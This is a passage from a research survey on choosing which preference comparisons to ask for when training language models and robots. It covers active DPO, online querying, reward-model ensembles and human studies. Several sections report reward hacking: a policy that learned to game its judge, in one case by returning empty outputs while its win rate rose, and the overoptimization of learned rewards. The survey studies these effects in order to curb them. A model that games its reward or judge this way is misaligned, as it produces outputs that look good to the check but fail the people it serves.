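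Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on writing summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, the current policy wrote three outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the selection rule chose 50 of them to query. A public reward model answered the queries and scored the final policies on 100 prompts. ActiveDPO generally achieved the highest average reward, though the methods had similar final rewards in one setting. Lin and colleagues note that selection rules tend to differ less on larger models.

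Muldrew and colleagues' selection rule did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that large implied margins are often wrong early in training, so labeling those pairs is useful, but that most are correct later, so the labels add little. They also found APO inconsistent, but the comparison was uneven because their version of APO kept choosing among the original outputs, while ActiveDPO received new outputs from the improving policy.

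In another experiment, they took two versions of Gemma-2B that had learned from different data and trained each on three sets of comparisons. The set that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. The best queries for DPO therefore depend on the policy being trained, even when the intended reward is the same.

### A negative result with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection with a version of the rule from Muldrew and colleagues, using more recent language models. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then selects the pairs with the largest implied margins. The experiments use online DPO, where the policy keeps generating new outputs as it trains.

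The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples from each. The judges included DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger reward model; Beaver, a safety-focused model; and three sizes of GPT-5. Each result is an average over three runs.

The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained policy's output to the starting model's. The rule had a higher average win rate than random selection in only 10 of the 27 combinations of dataset, policy and judge. Random selection had the higher average in all six combinations where a GPT-5 model was the judge. With GPT-5 mini on the harmlessness data, for example, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with pairs chosen by the rule.

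Win rates can be misleading, because a policy can learn to exploit the judge. In one case with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the policy ended up returning empty outputs for all 16 sampled prompts while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

The evidence that active selection prevents collapse is weak because there were so few runs. The active rule did give steadier results in some settings where training was prone to collapse. On the harmlessness data with Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points of accuracy with random pairs and almost nothing with chosen ones. But the standard deviation for random pairs was 15.9 points, which is about what one collapsed run out of three would produce. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B instead lost an average of 9.4 points with chosen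 pairs, again with a very large spread, and gained 1.1 with random pairs.

The rule also took longer to run. A cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on one graphics processor, about 20 times the 9 seconds for random selection. That is a serious drawback if a language model answers the queries cheaply, but if people answer them, three extra minutes of computing may cost much less than the labels.

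Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, and it did not measure epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of a policy's outputs measures how varied they are, which is a poor guide to how well anyone knows the reward. The size of the implied margin measures how strongly the policy favours one output, not how uncertain that preference is. The result is evidence against this rule in online DPO, but the experiment did not test Bayesian information gain or a reward model trained before the policy.

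### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in almost every part of the procedure.

| Study | What the rule favours | Candidate outputs | Training | Labels and scores from | Result compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Uncertain margins | Existing pairs | PPO on a learned reward | Sentiment classifier, reward model | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax | Uncertain winners | 30 different models | DPO, IPO, SimPO | Language model, benchmarks | Worse |
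| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS and DeltaUCB | Large gaps in quality | 30 different models | DPO, IPO, SimPO | Language model, benchmarks | Much better with DPO, similar with SimPO |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Large implied margins | The policy | DPO | GPT-4 | Slightly better |
| Lin and colleagues | Uncertain implied margins | The policy | DPO | Reward models | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | High entropy, then large implied margins | The policy | Online DPO | Reward models, GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

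The candidate pool probably explains much of why the gap-seeking rules succeeded and the rule that Oh and colleagues tested failed. A single policy's outputs tend to be similar in quality, so even the largest gap among them may be small. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to large models, most of the benefit also disappeared. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's outputs already provide good training data, which leaves little for a selection rule to improve.

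The two groups also estimated the gap differently. DRTS and DeltaUCB used a reward model that had already been trained extensively, while the other group used the policy's implied margin. That margin starts at zero and becomes informative only as training proceeds, and a large margin may just reflect something the policy has already learned.

The number of labels could help explain why Muldrew and colleagues found a gain where Oh and colleagues did not. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues drew on 10,000 examples per dataset. In the smaller experiments, the lead over random selection on film reviews shrank from six percentage points to two as the labels accumulated, which fits the suggestion that large implied margins are most useful early on. But on Reddit summaries the lead grew with more labels, so the evidence is mixed.

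The choice of judge alone can reverse a result. On UltraFeedback, with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B had a win rate of 81% with random pairs and 44% with chosen pairs. With Skywork as the judge, it had a win rate of 46% with random pairs and 53% with chosen pairs. In both cases, the method with the lower win rate had a large average drop in benchmark accuracy and a wide spread between runs.

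The training method is probably the most important difference for the proposal. A preference between two mediocre outputs can help a reward model score better ones, which reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for producing. DPO instead trains the policy directly on the mediocre outputs. InfoMax's poor results with DPO therefore do not show that reinforcement learning on its reward model would also fail. Melikidze and colleagues tested that kind of reward model only on a benchmark, where it did about as well as one trained on random pairs. The evidence that uncertainty-based queries improve a policy trained by reinforcement learning comes from Das and colleagues, whose two experiments used small models and simulated preferences.

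### Use in released models

None of these studies reports that a developer has used uncertainty-based queries to train a deployed model, though developers may do so without publishing it. The released models that Melikidze and colleagues describe used simpler methods. Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 learned from data pipelines that apply the same selection rule to every prompt, regardless of how uncertain the quality of the outputs is. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 learned from pairs of outputs from a large and a small model of the same family, an approach that DeltaQwen copies and that requires no estimate of uncertainty.

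## When the policy moves beyond the outputs that were compared

Queries asked before training can cover only the outputs that exist at that point. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards the outputs that the reward model scores highest. By the end of the run, the policy may mostly produce outputs unlike any that annotators compared, in which case much of the uncertainty about the reward for its outputs returns.

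### How uncertainty returns during training

Suppose the policy can change only how detailed its answers are. Let x be the amount of detail, measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and assume the starting policy's answers follow a bell curve around x = 0. More detail helps readers up to a point and then tires them, so let the intended reward be x − 0.1x², which peaks at x = 5.

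Annotators compare pairs of answers from the starting policy. Almost all of these answers lie between −3 and 3, where the reward is nearly linear. The rewards of two answers typically differ by about 1.4, and the squared term changes this difference by only about 0.2. A linear reward model therefore predicts the annotators' choices well and learns a score of roughly x.

Training then maximises that score under the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(x/β) and rescales. For a bell curve, this moves the average to 1/β without changing the spread, and the KL distance from the starting policy becomes 1/(2β²).

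| Penalty strength β | Average detail | KL distance | Gain in learned reward | Gain in intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 78 | 12.5 | −3.1 |

The learned reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, while the intended reward peaks at β = 0.2 and then falls below its starting value. Even at that peak, only about one in 3.5 million of the starting policy's answers is more detailed than the tuned policy's average answer. A realistic candidate pool would not contain such an answer, so no acquisition function could have selected it.

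An explicit belief about the reward would show part of the problem. Suppose the comparisons have narrowed the weight on detail to 1 ± 0.1. The margin between two typical starting answers is then uncertain by 0.14, but the margin between an average starting answer and one with x = 10 is uncertain by 1. If the reward model also allows a squared term, with a coefficient uncertain by 0.05, that adds about 0.1 to the first uncertainty and 5 to the second. The straight-line model has no squared term, so its uncertainty at x = 10 is still ±1, although its actual error there is 10. Liu and colleagues therefore treat this kind of failure as decision-making with a misspecified model, which a good fit to the observed comparisons cannot rule out.

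*Helping or Herding?* measured the effect with real reward models. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues, the accuracy of the 25 models had a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time.

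The researchers then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and compared the reward models' rankings of new outputs every 2,000 steps. Agreement between the reward models fell during training, and fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower between models that came from different pretraining runs. All the reward models had learned from the same comparisons, so the growing disagreement came from the change in the policy's outputs.

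### The rise and fall of the intended reward

The standard account of overoptimization dates from 2022, when Gao and colleagues plotted the learned reward and the hidden "gold" reward against KL distance from the starting policy. As that distance grew, the hidden reward rose, flattened and fell while the learned reward kept climbing. According to *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, the run seems healthy to a developer because the training reward is still going up, but evaluations of the model peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than before.

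For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the hidden reward with a short formula, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons used to train it. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). The policy is therefore best at about 14% of the KL distance at which the gain returns to zero.

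Better comparisons could help by letting training go further before the hidden reward peaks. If they raised a/b by 0.5, the peak would come at 2.7 times the KL distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the best KL budget depends on the number of comparisons, which matters for deciding when to stop training.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the policy's hidden reward at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only determined how far the policy moved. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-N sampling does for the same amount of optimisation, and they warn against using KL distance to compare the two methods.

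Best-of-N tests can miss overoptimization because they cover only small KL distances from the initial policy. The KL distance of best-of-N sampling is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for N = 1,000. In the example, the intended reward peaks at a distance of 12.5, which would require an N of at least about 730,000. Choosing among eight or 100 outputs therefore tests a reward model only at distances well short of that peak.

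Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. The 2024 paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the hidden reward and found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models tended to rely on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

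### Asking before training or during it

If training keeps producing new kinds of output, the obvious remedy is to keep collecting preferences on them. Asghari and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in March 2026, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the starting policy. They compared four procedures, each with one query per prompt.

| Procedure | Source of the compared outputs | Choice of pair | Updates |
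|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | Reward model, then policy, after all the answers are in |
| Periodic | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 answers | Random | Both retrained from their starting points each time |
| Online | Current policy | Two of 16 outputs at random | Both adjusted after every 64 answers |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The most informative pair among 16 outputs | Both adjusted after every 64 answers |

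In the last procedure, 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the probability that one output would beat another. The algorithm calculated the variance of these predictions for all 120 possible pairs of 16 outputs and queried the pair with the highest variance. For a prompt about the sentiment of a remark on drinking water, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

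A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, answered the queries with Bradley–Terry noise. It also scored each trained policy by its average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, of preferring that policy's output to the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 answers, the information-directed policy matched an offline policy trained on 200,000.

Online training and choosing queries both contributed to that tenfold saving. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, describes curves in which periodic and plain online training improved on offline training but fell short of the information-directed policy. Asghari and colleagues call the gains from both online learning and exploration "enormous" but do not quantify them separately.

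The comparison between the two online procedures is cleaner. They differ in how they choose the pair and in the part of the reward model on top of the language model, but Asghari and colleagues report that the larger version of that part did not help the other procedures. This is good evidence that choosing queries by uncertainty can improve a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the prompts were far more varied than those Das and colleagues used.

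The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret, because the two differed in more than the use of fresh outputs. The online procedures trained the policy partly on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 outputs, while the offline procedure used random pairs. They also added a small positive constant to every policy update, which kept them from improving for a while and then collapsing, as earlier online methods had.

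We can learn little about the headline result from periodic training, because its first 25,600 answers are about outputs from the starting policy. Up to that point, including at 20,000 answers, it is the same as offline training.

No procedure chose informative pairs before training the policy, although this is the most important comparison for the proposal to ask first. The offline procedure asked first but chose its queries at random. A well-chosen initial set might have recovered some of the tenfold saving, or very little if most of the useful pairs appear only once the policy has improved. Hu and colleagues argue that queries for training robots should follow the policy's current behaviour, which suggests the second possibility.

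Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method with a reward model. The result fits the earlier point that poor results with DPO are weak evidence against choosing queries when a reward model is used.

The paper's abstract goes further and projects a thousandfold saving, with a million answers doing the work of a billion. That figure comes from fitting

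win rate = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each curve, where n is the number of answers, and extending the curves. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data tested. The formula also assumes that enough answers would bring any procedure's win rate arbitrarily close to 100%. If a 9-billion-parameter model trained offline levels off at 90%, no number of answers would let it catch up, and if both procedures level off at the same point, the ratio could be almost anything.

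The same simulator answered the queries, judged the final policies and chose which offline checkpoint to keep, so the win rates measure only how well each policy learned the simulator's preferences. One published example suggests a real improvement, though. On a question about walking speed, the offline policy made an algebra mistake and rejected all four options, while the information-directed policy gave the right answer in fewer words.

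Asking throughout training also slows it down. At 64 answers per update, collecting 20,000 answers means pausing the run about 310 times to wait for annotators. The wait is negligible with a simulator, but with people the idle processors could cost more than the labels. Collecting all the answers before training avoids these pauses, and collecting them in a few large rounds is a compromise.

Online training doesn't guarantee exploration either. Some methods add a bonus to the training objective to steer the policy towards outputs whose reward is uncertain. Li, Oh and Li show in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that existing bonuses, when combined with a KL penalty, favour outputs that were already probable under the starting model. An algorithm can therefore keep collecting preferences while the policy rarely produces outputs that were improbable under that model.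 Asghari and colleagues use uncertainty to choose which pairs to compare instead of adding it to the policy's objective, but they could still choose only from outputs the current policy had generated.

### Training cautiously where the reward is uncertain

Some uncertainty about the reward will remain after the last query, however the queries are chosen. Policy training can then lower the reward of outputs for which the reward model's estimate is uncertain, as in the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues. The same uncertainty that makes an output worth asking about during query selection makes it risky to reward during policy training.

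In an early study from 2023, Coste and colleagues used synthetic labels to test three ways of combining scores from an ensemble of reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules, which are more cautious, reduced overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* later tested five-member ensembles with human comparisons. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than taking the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation.

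Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste's rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the belief about an output's reward with a gloomier one, but pays β times the KL distance between the two beliefs. The reward that survives the adversary's best choice is

effective reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

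where the average runs over the plausible rewards r. If the belief is Gaussian, this simplifies to the mean minus variance/(2β). As β grows, the formula approaches the plain average, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score.

Take ten reward models, eight of which score an output at +4 and two at −4. The average is 2.4.

| β | Effective reward, full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
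|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.3 |
| 0.5 | −3.2 | −9.0 |

At β = 0.5, the shortcut gives a score far below that of the most pessimistic member, because the scores are far from a bell curve when two members out of ten dissent. The variance is also hard to estimate, and Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members the estimate is typically off by about 71%. They still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score.

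In the earlier example, the best policy at β = 1 produces a rare output 75% of the time, and that output's score is too high by 10. If the ensemble's scores for the output have a standard deviation of 2, the penalty lowers its frequency to 29%. If the standard deviation is 4, the penalty lowers it to 0.1%, the output's frequency under the starting policy.

One argument against any such penalty is that, if the belief about the reward were right, training on the average reward under that belief would already give the highest expected intended reward, because the objective is linear in the reward. A penalty could then only lower that expected reward. It helps when the belief is overconfident or badly shaped, or when avoiding a rare disaster matters more than the average. Hahami and colleagues offer a derivation without experiments, and they stress that the penalty is useful only if the variance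 tracks real epistemic uncertainty.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports some of the largest effects, in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. The method reduces the reward where an ensemble's value estimates differ or annotators disagree. It therefore uses both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, since disagreement between annotators can reflect the lack of a settled view about an outcome. The method cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6% compared with nine other algorithms, and it kept safety violations near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations.

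The annotators were synthetic, and the 93.6% figure is the best result, from the grid worlds. The method also explicitly assumes that the reward error is bounded by a function that increases with the uncertainty. If the ensemble and the annotators agree on a wrong reward, this assumption fails, and the method does not discount the reward because the uncertainty is low.

*Pessimism's Paradox*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models, found that holding a policy close to its reference model during offline training can amplify reward hacking when the policy later learns online and produces outputs outside the reward model's data. This contradicts the common belief that conservative offline training makes online learning safer. A developer who collects preferences first, trains cautiously offline and then resumes training online therefore can't assume that the early caution will carry over.

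### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A penalty makes the policy avoid uncertain outputs, even good ones. An alternative is to find out which of them are good. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model for most comparisons during policy training and send the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that is slower but more accurate.

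Their reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 6,766 human comparisons, reads both outputs together and predicts the margin directly, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cannot pass for uncertainty. The last layer has a covariance matrix Σ of the Laplace kind, and the uncertainty of a pair is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

Here φ is the pair's features and λ is a scaling factor. If u exceeds a threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the predicted margin. Since u measures only epistemic uncertainty, a near-tie alone does not raise it.

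They compared this rule with sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random, and reported accuracy on two public sets of comparisons.

| Test set and share sent to the judge | No judge | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 9% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench, 42% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, 11% | 68.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 88.1% |
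| RM-Bench, 44% | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty estimates clearly identified pairs on which the reward model needed improvement. The judge took longer on those pairs than on random ones, which also suggests they were harder.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies on about 20,000 prompts, with four outputs per prompt. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy trained without the judge had a win rate of 28.1%. Sending about 18% of the pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8% when the most uncertain pairs were sent and 28.5% when random pairs were sent. When only about 6.5% were sent, the win rate was 28.9% with uncertain pairs and 26.5% with random ones. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, sending uncertain pairs worked better than sending random ones at the largest budget but slightly worse at the smallest.

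These gains are small, and the random baseline gives an idea of the noise. At two of the three budgets, the policy trained with random calls did worse on Arena-Hard than the one trained with no calls, although the judge is more accurate than the reward model. Either the benchmark scores fluctuate by a point or more between runs, or mixing the judge's near-certain verdicts with the reward model's graded margins does some harm. Nearly five points more reward accuracy than random routing on RM-Bench corresponds to a policy that scores one or two points higher.

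Xu and colleagues point out that human annotators could label the uncertain pairs instead, and that their answers could be added to the reward model's training data. Routing would then become active querying during policy training, and people would judge the outputs that an initial round of queries could not have included.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Like query selection, penalties based on disagreement miss any error that all the reward models share. In *Helping or Herding?*, even ensembles with separately pretrained members failed to prevent several such errors, because every member scored the flawed outputs highly. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote wordy ones, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

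Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. Suppose J reward models have errors of variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between models. Then:

- variance of the averaged score's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)
- expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

If four models with σ² = 1 have independent errors, the averaged error has a variance of 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.75. If their errors are identical, the variance of the averaged error rises to 1 while the disagreement falls to zero, so the ensemble is least reliable when its members agree completely.

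In tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. Their formula gives a correlation of about 0.56 for that result, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. Adding any amount to an output's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves every score unchanged. An ensemble that overrates wordy answers by 3 therefore gives the same scores as an accurate ensemble would if wordy answers really were better by 3. Any acquisition function or penalty computed from those scores has the same value in both cases.

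Training then favors the overrated outputs. If a policy picks the highest-scoring of K outputs, the winning score overstates quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any constant added to every score for that prompt. This limit assumes that the averaged error has variance v and tails no heavier than a bell curve's. For the panel of four, v = 0.67 if σ² = 1, so the limit is 1.6 for K = 7 and 3.0 for K = 1,000.

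More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not help much. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a very small language model had written to each of 120 school mathematics problems. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The plain average selected a correct answer for 10.0% of all 120 problems, and the average with an uncertainty penalty did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Using five models did improve on using one, by 2.8 percentage points on average, and it reduced how much the scores overstated the chosen answer's quality. With so few correct answers to find, the test could have missed moderate differences between the ways of combining scores.

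Queries have an advantage over penalties here because an annotator's answer is evidence from outside the ensemble. A single comparison of a wordy answer with a concise one could begin to correct the shared preference. But an algorithm that selects pairs by disagreement will rarely select that comparison, and DUO, the method for robots, discards pairs on which its reward models agree. Random selection includes such pairs in proportion to how often they occur, so reserving part of the label budget for random pairs would give some chance of catching a shared error. Afrin and Shihab also ran a small trial of DPO on comparisons selected by disagreement, but with three training runs it could neither establish a benefit nor rule one out.

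Distance from familiar outputs is a possible warning sign that does not depend on disagreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to compress each output into a few features that predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, outputs that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's outputs in this compressed space. The method penalises that distance during reinforcement learning. It also tracks the share of outputs so distant that a bell curve fitted to the starting model's outputs would produce them less than 1% of the time. A rising share is a signal to stop the run.

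This could detect an error shared by the whole ensemble, provided the outputs look unusual. In the example about detail, it would flag answers with x = 10. It would also flag excellent answers of a kind the starting model never wrote, and the penalty would discourage the policy from producing those too. No measure of distance will flag a slight preference for confident wording that the whole ensemble shares, because that preference affects ordinary outputs.

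The remaining option is to check the scores against a reference that does not share their errors. For mathematics, this can be an exact answer key. For open-ended writing, developers often use another model as the reference, but independent noise in that model's scores cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the reward models. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with unrelated errors would solve this problem. They tried two reference models from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

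## Studies with human respondents

Most of the experiments described so far used programs as annotators. Many of these programs either followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning algorithm also assumed, or always picked the output with the higher hidden reward. People, by contrast, may be unable to tell two options apart, or may favour a quality unrelated to merit. They also disagree with one another, so there may be no single reward that explains their answers.

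### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal can favour near-identical options because it depends only on how evenly the predicted answers split. Information gain also depends on how uncertain the respondent would be under each plausible reward. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Asking Easy Questions* that information gain therefore needs no separate rule to keep questions easy.

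In their 2021 journal paper, Bıyık and colleagues tested the two criteria with people. Fifteen participants answered queries about a driving simulator and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and twelve answered queries about a real robot arm. The participants first ranked the features of the behaviour, which encouraged them to answer consistently. They then answered 30 queries in random order, 15 chosen using each criterion, without knowing which criterion was used for each query. After each one, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice was and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

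Participants found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs in the two simulated tasks, with no significant difference on the real arm. At the end of each simulated task, they watched a behaviour optimised for the reward learned with each criterion, and they significantly preferred the one based on information gain in both tasks (p < 0.05).

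That last result is direct human evidence that the choice of queries can affect how well the resulting behaviour suits people, because both criteria used the same number of answers and the people who gave those answers judged the behaviour. Information gain beat volume removal, but the study had no random baseline, so it does not show whether information gain also beats random queries.

The study also measured how easy people found the questions, but not how often they answered wrongly. Bıyık and colleagues could count wrong answers only for simulated users, whose true reward they knew. Those users made fewer mistakes on queries chosen by information gain, especially the early ones.

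Another way to reduce mistakes is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(first preferred) = σ(margin − δ)

P(second preferred) = σ(−margin − δ)

The remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, a person gives that answer 46% of the time when the two options are exactly tied. At a margin of 2, the person picks the worse option 5% of the time, compared with 12% when forced to choose. In simulations, the extra option greatly improved volume removal, but information gain still learned faster.

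A question can be hard for a person to answer even if it has a clear winner under every plausible reward. For example, a passenger may struggle to weigh a faster journey against a smoother one, although the algorithm predicts a confident choice. Bıyık and colleagues also tried adding a term to the query-selection objective that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature, because people may find these easier to interpret, but they tested it only on simulated users.

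Questions can also affect what people think the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned (2022)* points out that people may find informative questions arbitrary and misleading. It proposes choosing questions that also reveal what the robot has learned so far. In simulations, online surveys and in-person studies, robots that did this learned as quickly as robots using leading methods.

### Demonstrations before questions

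People can also show a robot what they want. Bıyık and colleagues recommend collecting such demonstrations before asking any preference queries, and they give a proof that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. The argument has two steps:

1. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, because the robot does not choose it.
2. The robot can choose better queries if it already has the information from the demonstrations.

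The second step holds for a single query. With several queries, it assumes that greedy selection after the demonstrations does at least as well as the sequence chosen without them, which is not guaranteed. In simulations of four tasks, with 100 runs each, starting with demonstrations did consistently better, but only slightly.

Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than the order. In three simulated tasks, a robot with one demonstration and 10 queries learned the reward as well as a robot with 20 to 35 queries and no demonstration.

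A separate study with 15 people compared two ways of teaching the real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. One system learned from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration and 15 queries it chose by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues set these amounts so that both would learn the reward about equally well from a simulated teacher.

A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy on each learned reward, and participants watched both policies run on the real arm in a changed setting. They judged the robot taught partly by queries better at the task and preferred it for future use (p < 0.05 for both). Many participants had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. Some rewards learned only from demonstrations weighted obstacle avoidance so heavily that the robot never reached for the goal. Results with the simulated teacher had not predicted this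 gap.

Participants did not find the system with queries easier to use. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the robot to generate each query, and one found the queries tricky to understand.

In the simulated version of the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one. The poor demonstrations had concentrated the belief further from the true reward, and the queries then had to correct it.

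### How a wrong answer model makes the belief confidently wrong

Preference answers can mislead an algorithm in the same way. Suppose only two hypotheses remain, that users want accuracy or that users want length. Each query pairs a long output with a shorter, more accurate one, and under each hypothesis the preferred output's reward is higher by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each answer shifts the log-odds between the hypotheses by 2, towards length if the annotator picks the longer output and towards accuracy otherwise.

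Users actually want accuracy. But the annotators are in a hurry, and they pick the longer output 60% of the time whatever its merit. The average shift per query is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 in favour of length

If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the expected log-odds after 25 queries are 10, or about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong hypothesis. At those odds, the entropy of the belief is less than a thousandth of a bit. In about 15% of runs, accuracy would still end up as the more probable hypothesis. More queries make that less likely, because the expected log-odds rise to 40 after 100 queries.

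Choosing informative queries makes this problem worse. If the longer output is also the more accurate one in half of randomly drawn pairs, both hypotheses predict the same winner in those pairs, and the answers do not shift the belief. With random pairs, the expected log-odds after 25 queries would then be only 5, or odds of about 150 to 1. Selecting queries by information gain avoids the pairs on which the hypotheses agree, so the belief moves towards the wrong answer twice as fast.

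The belief can become overconfident even if the annotators are unbiased. If they answered every query by tossing a coin, there would be a 69% chance that the odds favoured one of the hypotheses by at least 400 to 1 after 25 queries. The update treats each answer as fairly reliable evidence, so a small surplus of heads or tails is enough to produce such odds.

Low posterior uncertainty means that few of the rewards under consideration fit the respondents' answers well, given the assumed model of how people answer. The best-fitting reward may still be far from the intended one, so low uncertainty is not evidence of alignment.

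Comparing predicted answers with actual ones can expose some of these errors. The length hypothesis predicts that annotators will pick the longer output about 88% of the time, but they do so only about 60% of the time. A more flexible reward model would pass this check because it could reduce the margin for length from 2 to 0.4 and predict the 60% rate exactly. However, a policy trained on it would still learn to write longer outputs.

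### What one reward learns from a divided group

A single reward can also fit a group's answers well without describing anyone in the group. Suppose 60% of people prefer a concise output by a margin of 2, and 40% prefer a detailed one by the same margin. The concise output wins 58% of the comparisons, so a reward model learns to favour it by a margin of 0.31. With 10,000 answers, the standard error of that margin would be only 0.02, although every person has a margin of 2 in one direction or the other.

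An algorithm that pools the answers would treat this pair as a near-tie and might stop asking about it. Even so, with a penalty strength of β = 0.1, a margin of 0.31 multiplies the policy's odds of producing the concise output by about 22, so the 40% who want detail would rarely get it.

Pooled comparisons may not recover the group's average reward either. Suppose 70% of readers prefer a recipe without an allergy warning by a reward margin of 2, while 30% prefer the warning by a margin of 6. If rewards are comparable between people, the average reward is 0.4 higher with the warning. But readers would choose the version without it in 62% of comparisons, and the reward model would score that version 0.48 higher. A strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one because a person can only pick one of the two outputs.

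In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues describe one alternative, making the weights in the reward depend on information about the annotator so different people can have different rewards. They leave open which of these rewards developers can identify from sparse and conflicting comparisons.

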